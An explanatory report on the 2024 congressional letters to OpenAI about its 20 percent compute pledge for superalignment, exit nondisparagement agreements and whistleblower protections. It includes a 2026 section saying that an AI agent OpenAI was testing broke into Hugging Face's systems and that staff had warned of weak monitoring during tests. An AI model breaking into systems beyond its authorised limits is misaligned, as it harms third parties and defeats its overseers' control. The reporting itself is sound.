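# The 2024 congressional letters to OpenAI on safety promises, nondisparagement agreements and whistleblowers

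## The resignations and warnings of May to July 2024

In July and August 2024, eight members of the United States Congress sent three letters to OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. They asked whether the company would keep a pledge to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research, whether it would release staff from agreements never to criticise it, and how employees could report risks. In the ten weeks before the first letter, senior safety researchers resigned, a journalist obtained the contract that departing staff had to sign, and current and former employees took their concerns to the press and a federal regulator.

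### OpenAI and its Superalignment team

In 2024, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, but OpenAI raised money and sold products as a "capped-profit" company, which limits what its investors can earn. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as AI generally smarter than humans, benefits everyone. According to Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, a report for the news site Vox, this structure was supposed to make the company more accountable. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had pointed to the board's power to fire him as a safeguard. The board fired him in November 2023, but he soon returned and most of the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, had taken part in the firing. He publicly regretted it and was mostly absent from the company afterwards.

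Sutskever also led the Superalignment team with the researcher Jan Leike. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and this team was to do it for systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike gave their reasons in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the post that launched the team on 5 July. Developers relied on human feedback to steer their models. People judged a model's answers, and training pushed the model toward the answers they preferred. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Sutskever and Leike expected it to fail for a system whose work no human could check, and they said that nobody at OpenAI yet had a replacement.

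They planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at great scale on the alignment problem. To get there, they meant to use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems on tasks too hard for unaided humans. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the compute it had already secured. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train, run and study AI models. This research consists largely of training and probing models, so a team can do little of it without compute.

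### The departures

Safety staff had been leaving for months before either leader did. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. In April OpenAI fired two other members of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned the same month. He had told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", and later said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed.

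At least seven safety researchers had left OpenAI since November 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which summarizes a Vox report by Sigal Samuel. Samuel's anonymous sources blamed a gradual loss of trust in Altman. The list depends on who counts as a safety researcher. In *OpenAI: Exodus*, the blogger thezvi also counts seven, but leaves out Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, and adds Ryan Lowe. The Superalignment team had about 20 members in late 2023, though not everyone on these lists belonged to it.

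Aschenbrenner disputes the reason for his dismissal. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account he gave in a podcast interview. He says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to stop spies, particularly Chinese ones, from stealing its models and methods. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. He also says that when OpenAI fired him, he was told the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. This is only his side, since OpenAI had not replied more than a week after the interview.

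On 14 May OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would replace him as chief scientist. The company had presented GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, the day before. In a warm farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, while Leike at first wrote only "I resigned."

Leike explained his resignation on 17 May in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought far more of the company's effort should go into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that its research had become harder and harder to do.

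By then the Superalignment team no longer existed, ten months into its four-year project. OpenAI told reporters that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research and had begun doing so "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the company had started to break up the team before the team's leaders resigned. Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety staff, on the same argument that safety work should happen throughout the organisation and not in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety work and a say in decisions.

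Altman wrote that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". A day later he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published a longer answer. They pointed to the safety work on earlier models and the company's framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and said they would accept later release dates if a system had not yet met their safety bar. They did not mention compute, which was Leike's most concrete complaint and the easiest to check. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the promised share of compute.

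On the same day as Leike's posts, Piper offered an explanation for why people who left OpenAI said so little. She had seen the contract that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It included a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep a company's confidential information secret, which is common in Silicon Valley. It also included a lifelong nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, even by saying things that were true or already public. Signers could not even admit that the NDA existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned by working there, which for many at OpenAI was worth more than their salary.

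Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman acknowledged the provision the next day and said the company was already changing it. A spokesperson said OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Because criticizing the company could cost departing researchers their equity, a friendly farewell from one of them is weak evidence that the person was content.

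On 28 May OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to prepare recommendations for the full board. In the post announcing the committee, the company said it was already training its next frontier model, the successor to the one behind ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024).

### The "right to warn" letter

A week later, on 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of them were from OpenAI. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Four current and two former employees signed anonymously. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the current employees feared retaliation. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Three prominent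 AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they stood to lose money from effective oversight. Until governments supervise the companies properly, the signers said, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements allowed those employees to raise concerns only with the company they were worried about.

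The signers thought existing whistleblower law did not solve this. That law bars employers from punishing people for making protected disclosures, which are usually reports of illegal conduct. Many of the dangers the signers had in mind involved no illegal conduct because they were not yet regulated.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, show the gap with an invented case. A company's own tests reveal that its new model can, with some coaxing, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and it misstates the test results in public. An employee then reports the real results in confidence to a government agency. A prosecutor might find some broad criminal statute to use after a disaster, but it is very uncertain whether the company has broken the law, and so it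 is doubtful whether the employee could do anything if the company fired them. An employee who knows this may well keep quiet. (The false public statements are probably the weakest part of the example, since those might be illegal on their own.)

Bullock and Arnold add that California's whistleblower statute, the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, covers only reports of legal violations. Federal employees, however, were already protected when they reported "substantial and specific" dangers, as were railroad workers who reported hazardous conditions.

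The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits.
2. To set up a process, anonymous in a way that staff can verify, for taking concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may raise such concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
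4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The request about confidential information met resistance even among people who worried about AGI. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, called the spirit of the letter sensible but thought that this part would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit. Releasing a lab's confidential information can be dangerous in itself, he argued, and a promise that covered only discussion of risk without such material would have been enough. He also feared for a bargain that he thought had served everyone well: lab employees could worry about AGI in public as much as they liked, as long as they kept secrets. (Achiam later led OpenAI's mission alignment team, which the company broke up in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment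 team*.)

The signers had anticipated part of this. They accepted that staff should not release secrets unnecessarily and should first use a company's anonymous process once an adequate one existed. But they did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and until there was an adequate one, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. Achiam's reading seems close to right for that interim period. His description of employees speaking freely is less convincing. It may have been accurate for people who still worked at OpenAI, but the exit contract had barred those who left from any criticism of the company.

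Nanda said he had no particular warning about his current or former employers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to earn public trust, and because he wanted to make clear that the letter was about more than OpenAI. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Her statement did not address any of the four requests.

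### The July reports

More stories followed in July. Five senators soon cited them in a letter to Altman (U.S. Senate, 2024), along with Samuel's report on the departures, the New York Times story about the "right to warn" group, Fortune's story on compute and a later Vox article about the exit documents.

The New York Times revealed on 4 July that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's reprint, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives had told employees about the break-in, but Fortune (2024) noted that it had not been public until then. The story gave some support to Aschenbrenner's complaint that security was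 too weak.

On 12 July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model it presented the day before Sutskever left. Senator Chuck Grassley later summarised the article in a letter, writing that several employees had admitted the company "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols to launch the model (Grassley, 2024).

The next day the same newspaper reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets. They accused OpenAI of breaking existing law through employee agreements that barred staff from airing safety risks. The "right to warn" signers, by contrast, had asked for protection where no law applied.

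## The three letters, their legal force and the replies

On 22 July 2024, nine days after the Washington Post reported on the complaint filed with the SEC, five senators wrote to Altman. Grassley sent his own letter on 1 August, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent another on 8 August. All three were oversight letters, which request information, and no law obliged OpenAI to answer them. OpenAI replied to the five senators in writing within nine days. Its only public reply to Grassley seems to have been a spokesperson's statement, and it is unclear whether OpenAI answered Warren and Trahan.

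| Date | Signatories | Deadline | Main demands | Known reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 July 2024 | Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner (Democrats) and Angus King (independent) | 13 August | Twelve questions on the 20 percent compute pledge, employee agreements, ways to raise concerns, security, outside testing and monitoring after release | Letter from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, 31 July |
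| 1 August 2024 | Senator Chuck Grassley (Republican) | 15 August | Three questions on changes to employee agreements, staff requests to disclose information to federal authorities, and SEC investigations | Spokesperson's statement, 1 August; apparently no public written reply |
| 8 August 2024 | Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (Democrats) | 22 August | Five groups of questions on the staff hotline, the employee handbook, nondisparagement agreements, safety review and Altman's conflicts of interest | Unclear |

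### The five senators and Kwon's reply

Schatz, who represents Hawaii, led the group of five. The senators gave two main reasons for writing (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). First, OpenAI had begun working with national security and defence agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure, where the senators considered vulnerable AI systems unacceptable. Second, the recent press reports raised doubts about whether OpenAI was keeping its public promises about safety, including voluntary commitments that it and other AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

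Four of the twelve questions concerned employees. The senators asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent nondisparagement agreements, whether it would remove other terms that could penalise critics, and how staff could raise concerns. They also asked whether OpenAI followed the rules it sets for its suppliers, which must ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a way to report problems. Three more questions were about testing by outsiders, including whether US government agencies could examine the next model before release. The others covered compute, protection against theft, misuse of released models, and the White House commitments.

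Nine of the twelve questions were yes-or-no, some with follow-ups. A company can answer such a question with a yes and a description of its policies. Only the last was a request for documents.

Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the whistleblowers who had gone to the SEC, told the Washington Post that the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to cure the chilling effect on employees, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

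Kwon replied on 31 July, 13 days before the deadline. The Washington Post put his letter online, but this report relies on the passages that Warren and Trahan, press reports and commentators quoted. He told the senators that OpenAI was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", NDTV (2024) reported. He said OpenAI stood by the 20 percent pledge and would not enforce nondisparagement agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. He also pointed to the new Safety and Security Committee.

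At least one answer did not address the senators' question. They had asked OpenAI to give up any power to keep critics out of tender offers, the organised sales in which holders of a private company's equity can sell it for cash. Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Under that promise, a former employee could keep every share and still have no chance to sell.

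The next day on X, Altman repeated some of Kwon's points. He restated the 20 percent pledge and said OpenAI was working on an agreement to give early access to its next model to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. He also wrote that the company wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns.

### Grassley's request for records

Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had campaigned for more than a decade against nondisclosure agreements that stop employees from reporting wrongdoing. His letter to Altman made public a request for records that his staff had already raised with OpenAI's staff on 19 and 29 July. His spokesperson, Clare Slattery, said they had asked for documents about past and current employment agreements and that OpenAI had not yet provided them, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Press Herald.

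Grassley had obtained a copy of the letter that the whistleblowers sent to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July, and he kept close to its subject. He wanted to know three things:

1. Whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, with copies of any new versions.
2. How many times since the start of 2023 employees had asked the company to let them disclose information to federal authorities, with the records of each request and whether OpenAI had permitted the disclosure.
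3. How many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in the same period, with the basis and outcome of each.

These requests call for copies and numbers, so a general assurance would not fully answer any of them. The second request is less useful than it looks, because if staff believed they needed the company's permission to talk to a regulator, many would probably not have asked for it. A count of zero could mean that nobody had anything to report or that nobody dared to ask.

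OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the same day that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. She added that OpenAI had voided nondisparagement provisions in May and had "since updated our documents accordingly". Another spokesperson, Hannah Wong, had said in July that the company had removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. Bourgeois partly answered Grassley's first question, but without the copies he wanted, and did not address his other two.

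OpenAI does not seem to have published anything further in reply to Grassley. This is only weak evidence that he received nothing, because congressional offices choose whether to publish the letters they receive. Warner's office, for example, posted a letter from May 2024 in which Makanju (2024), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, answered Warner's questions about AI and elections. OpenAI could also have shown records to Grassley's staff in private.

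### How Warren and Trahan used Kwon's reply

Warren and Trahan, both from Massachusetts, wrote eight days after Kwon answered the senators, and they drew on his letter, citing it by page number. They said they wanted to find out whether Congress needed to step in to protect people who warn about harms from AI (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). They mentioned whistleblower bills they had already introduced for other fields and cited the two earlier letters as a sign of growing concern in both parties.

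Their usual method was to take an assurance from Kwon's letter and ask for the evidence behind it:

- Kwon had written that in March 2024 OpenAI introduced an Integrity Line, through which staff could report concerns anonymously. Warren and Trahan asked how the company had told employees about it, how many reports had come in, how many had reached the board, what had come of them, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who made one.
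- He had written that the employee handbook banned retaliation and allowed staff to report to any government agency. They asked for every version of the handbook since January 2022, and which document governed if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted.
- He had written that OpenAI told current and former staff in May that it was voiding their nondisparagement terms, and followed up in July. They asked for both messages and the revised documents.
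- He had written that a Deployment Safety Board would approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. They asked what that level was and how the board made its decisions.
- He had written that OpenAI was moving towards an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. They asked whether the institute would be able to delay or stop a release.

The question about conflicting documents was probably the most important of these for employees. A handbook may allow staff to talk to any agency while a contract they signed requires them to get permission. If the contract prevails, the handbook gives them little protection. Warren and Trahan also asked what more OpenAI would do to end the "code of silence" that the whistleblowers had described to the SEC. This came close to Kohn's objection, since changing a contract's wording does not by itself persuade staff that they are free to speak.

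They also went beyond Kwon's letter by asking for an account of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, a flowchart of the release process that showed who could veto a launch, and the conflicts-of-interest policy that OpenAI had reportedly adopted after Altman's return. Their five groups of questions had 19 lettered parts, many of which called for internal documents or figures. These questions were harder to answer with a statement of policy than the senators' in July. But OpenAI also had more reason not to answer, because a full reply would have exposed much more of how the company worked.

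### What an oversight letter can compel

An oversight letter does not by itself legally require the recipient to answer. The House and Senate can compel answers, and they have delegated that power to their committees. A committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). If the recipient refuses, Congress can seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to declare that the recipient must comply. The investigation must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose.

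Individual members of Congress may ask for voluntary cooperation and do their own research, but they cannot open an official committee investigation or issue a subpoena. The same limits apply to a committee's ranking member, who leads the minority party's members on it. In *Exxon Corp. v. FTC* (1978), a federal appeals court said that the power to compel disclosure lies with Congress and its committees, "not solely" with individual members. The Department of Justice later quoted that passage in an opinion on requests to the executive branch.

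In 2024 Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House. Two of the five senators who wrote in July chaired committees, Warner on intelligence and Schatz on Indian affairs. But all five signed as "United States Senator", not on behalf of a committee, and wrote that they "request" information. In a press release the next day, the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) called the letter an effort "to demand answers", which made political sense but overstated the letter's legal force.

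Any subpoena would probably have come from the Senate commerce, science and transportation committee, where Schatz was a senior member and Luján and Welch also sat. *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) covers the rules for 2021 and 2022. The 2024 rules were probably similar, since committees tend to keep most of their rules from one two-year Congress to the next. Under the commerce committee's rules, the chair could issue a subpoena if the ranking member approved or failed to object within 72 hours, not counting weekends. If the ranking member objected, the chair needed a committee vote. The three senators would therefore have had to persuade their own chair, and then either the ranking Republican or enough colleagues to win a vote.

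Warren faced a similar barrier on the banking committee, which oversees the SEC. The committee's chair also needed the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote. Trahan belonged to the minority in the House.

Grassley was the only one of the eight to sign with a committee title, as ranking member of the Budget Committee. The title may make his letter look more official than the others. It gave him staff, one of whom he named as the contact for OpenAI's reply, but no power to compel an answer. Even with the chair's support, he might not have got a subpoena from the committee, because it is doubtful that its jurisdiction covered a private AI company's employment contracts. His position improved in January 2025, when Republicans took control of the Senate and he became chair of the Judiciary Committee. Under that committee's 2021 rules, however, the chair needed the ranking member's agreement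 or a committee vote to issue a subpoena.

OpenAI still had reasons to reply in 2024. Senators vote on laws that could bind the company, and Schatz had been writing AI bills since 2018. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that regulation of AI was essential. Ignoring five senators after that would have been awkward and would have added to that month's bad press. These were reasons to send a letter, but they gave the company much less reason to include facts that would embarrass it.

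### Casar's letters of 2026

Two years later, OpenAI had a similar exchange with members of the House. In July 2026 it acknowledged that an AI agent it was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 10 August Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California wrote to Altman with 27 other Democrats. They asked 23 numbered questions, many with several parts, requested the release of the incident's logs, and set a deadline of 24 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They also wrote that Congress must hold hearings and conduct a full investigation, but they could not start either themselves because Republicans controlled the House.

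OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It said it was developing ways to shut AI systems down automatically, would monitor their actions more closely and had tightened its testing arrangements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It also referred the lawmakers to already public material, including a blog post, a conference presentation and assessments by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but did not provide the logs.

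Casar (2026) replied on 2 September, "Your response was insufficient," and listed nine matters from the first letter that OpenAI had not dealt with. Some required numbers, such as how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. Others required a yes or no, such as whether OpenAI had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency. He did not accept the outside assessments as a substitute for the logs, because OpenAI had chosen the investigators and given them six days of supervised access. He asked for full answers by 15 September. No second reply from OpenAI seems to be public.

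Casar had the same complaint about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and had received a letter about its own security incidents on the same day. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had also withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions.

By 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had followed with 16 questions to OpenAI about the same incident and asked for answers by 1 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Republicans controlled the Senate, so Hawley had a better chance than Casar of getting a subpoena if OpenAI refused to answer, but his questions were no more binding than Casar's until a committee issued one.

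Casar later found another gap in the August reply, one that was not among the nine matters he listed in September. The first letter had asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of the risk of such an incident. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman again, mainly about the dismissal of three safety researchers. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they said that two employees had warned executives months before the incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that the August reply had not mentioned the warnings. The lawmakers cited the New York Times for the account of how executives had responded.

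## The pledge of 20 percent of computing power

The five senators first asked about OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power, made when it launched the Superalignment team in July 2023. Kwon answered that the company was keeping the pledge. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI never explained how it would count the compute, and different methods give very different amounts.

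### The terms of the pledge

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement. In the opening lines, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said that it would dedicate this compute "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people. The pledge therefore had three terms:

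- The 20 percent applied to compute "secured to date", a fixed amount. Anything that OpenAI bought after July 2023 added nothing to it. Leike told Wiblin, who interviewed him that summer for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the amount included everything OpenAI could already use and everything it had placed purchase orders for.
- The period was four years, which end in July 2027. OpenAI gave no schedule for the years in between.
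- The purpose was the alignment of superintelligence. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work came on top of its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks.

The announcement was less clear about who would get the compute. The opening lines suggest the new team would. But OpenAI also called the team its "chief basic research bet" and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute".

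Leike's interviews from that summer support the broader reading. He told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence", apparently correcting himself. When Wiblin suggested that the team might have an extremely large amount of compute per person, Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team that was better at running things at scale might then use much of the compute.

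Many people missed the details of the pledge. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI had a new team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". That wording assigns all the pledged compute to one team and omits that the amount was fixed.

Wiblin told Leike that some people had noted the pledge was a fixed amount, which might end up small next to 20 percent of all the compute OpenAI would have in later years. Leike did not dispute this, but he thought the pledge should be compared with what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment, and said it was much more than a threefold increase. He was also fairly confident that his team could get more compute later if it had a good plan for using it.

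### How much compute the pledge could mean

The word "compute" is also ambiguous. It can mean a stock of chips or the work those chips do over a period. A company that sets aside 20 of its 100 chips for four years gives up 80 chip-years of work. If it instead promises a fifth of the work its chips do in one year, it gives up only 20 chip-years, which it can spread over the four years as it likes.

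In this example with invented figures, a company can do 100 units of computing in the first year, and its capacity triples each year after that. The table compares three pledges: 20 units in total, spread evenly over the years; 20 units every year; and 20 percent of each year's capacity.

| Year | Total capacity | 20 units once | 20 units every year | 20 percent of each year's capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
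| 1 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 20 | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | 20 | 540 |
| Total | 4,000 | 20 | 80 | 800 |
| Share of total capacity | 100% | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |

OpenAI's pledge covered only compute "secured to date", so it did not amount to the 800 units in the last column, which someone who heard only "20 percent of its compute" would probably expect. The wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI owed 20 units or 80, but both are small compared with the company's capacity by the fourth year.

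The growth rate in the example is realistic. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), puts the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing, accounts for this and estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. If the invented company grew that fast, its four-year total would be 8,500 units, and the two fixed pledges would be about 0.2 and 0.9 percent of that.

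By Friar's figures, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of its 2025 capacity. This rough estimate is probably too low, because the pledge also covered chips on order, and OpenAI has not said how many there were. If those orders had raised the total to OpenAI's full 2024 capacity, a fifth would be 0.12 gigawatts, still only about 6 percent of the 2025 capacity.

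### Fortune's account of the refused requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the Fortune story that the senators cited, drew on half a dozen anonymous sources to report that the Superalignment team did not get a fixed share of the company's computing power. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below 20 percent of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers who started something new between reviews could request extra "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests.

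The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune's questions.

The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

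The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped coming to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, Sutskever's absence may largely explain why the team lost its compute. The other account is worse for OpenAI, since it suggests the company was not delivering on the pledge even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was there to argue for it.

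The team very likely got much less computing power than it wanted, and much less than 20 percent. Several anonymous sources agreed on the main point, and Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI also had an obvious interest in correcting the story if it was wrong. Anonymous sources can have grievances, but these people said they feared losing their jobs or equity if they spoke openly.

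That does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. The company disbanded the team only ten months into the four years, and Kahn's sources may not have known how much compute other teams were using on the same problem. One of them said nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years with most of the compute coming in the fourth.

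This last possibility would suit a company whose capacity is growing quickly. Suppose the invented company owes 20 units and hands over one in each of the first three years. The remaining 17 units would have been 17 percent of its capacity in the first year but are only 0.6 percent in the fourth.

There were also some scientific reasons to start slowly. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's existing methods was ready to run at large scale. He expected the team to need the most compute after it had built its planned AI researcher. But these reasons cannot explain why managers refused requests for projects the team already wanted to do. OpenAI had also given itself the same four years to solve the problem, so compute that arrived near the end would have left little time to use the results.

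### The senators' question and Kwon's answer

The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz). They cited the original announcement in a footnote, but their paraphrase changed its meaning. Kwon's answer changed it again, and so did Altman's post on X repeating the pledge a day later (reproduced by NDTV).

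| Statement | 20 percent of what | Over what period | For what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| The senators' question, 22 July 2024 | "its computing resources" | Not stated | "research on AI safety" |
| Kwon's reply, 31 July 2024 | "the computing resources we had secured" | "a multi-year period" | "AI safety", across the company |
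| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | "the computing resources" | Not stated | "safety efforts across the entire company" |

The senators seemed to be asking about a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI had, 800 units in the example, which made their version more demanding than the original pledge. But they also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made it easier to meet because safety covers much more of what OpenAI does.

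Kwon returned to the fixed amount without pointing out that the senators had described it differently. A reader who did not know the original wording could easily miss the significance of "had secured". He kept the senators' broader purpose but replaced the four years with a period with no stated end. Altman left out the word "secured". Taken literally, his sentence committed OpenAI to the much larger amount, but he began it with "as we said last july", so he probably did not mean to promise anything new.

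The senators' question also made it easier to avoid giving a number. If the answer was yes, they wanted a description of the steps OpenAI was taking. If it was no, they instead wanted the percentage of its compute that went to safety research. Kwon wrote that OpenAI continued "to uphold this commitment", which amounts to a yes, so he did not have to give a percentage. His answer on compute did not describe any steps either.

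### Did Kwon rewrite the pledge?

Kwon also told the senators that OpenAI had "always intended" the pledge to cover safety work throughout the company, rather than the work of a single team. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows how AI companies handle safety, called this "straightforward gaslighting". He argued that OpenAI had announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and that as far as he knew everyone, including people at OpenAI, had taken the compute to be for Superalignment. He acknowledged that he had not found a fully explicit statement from the company saying so.

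He later corrected himself after rereading the passage about "many teams", and accepted that OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, whoever worked on it. He still thought the promise excluded much of the company's other safety work, such as the final training of models before release and the work of teams concerned with near-term risks.

He also maintained that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the pledge by refusing the team compute and giving it no plan for when more would come, even if the literal wording allowed the company to wait until 2027. He thought most people were confused about whether the 20 percent applied to all of OpenAI's compute or only to what it had in July 2023, and that Kwon's sentence about the amount was close to the most misleading way of saying the latter.

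The corrected version of his criticism is much stronger than the original. Kwon was right that the pledge was not just for one team, and Leike had said the same a year earlier, when he had no reason to help OpenAI avoid criticism. But Kwon's "always" is hard to defend as a description of the pledge's purpose. OpenAI had said in 2023 that the new work was in addition to its work on the safety of current models. Leike made the same distinction to Wiblin, saying that stopping people from getting around ChatGPT's safeguards and watching for abuse were important and had to continue, but that his own project was about "alignment problems that we don't really have yet".

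OpenAI could reply that the distinction is blurry. It had written in the announcement that researchers could use existing models to study many of the problems of superintelligence. A method for catching deception in a current model might well help catch it in a much more capable one. Kahn wrote that Altman and Brockman had also described a new approach after Leike resigned, with much more emphasis on testing the models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. On that view, some of the safety work on current models would count towards the pledge. Including all of it would still be hard to justify, since a filter that stops ChatGPT from producing spam, for example, has little to do with controlling a superintelligence.

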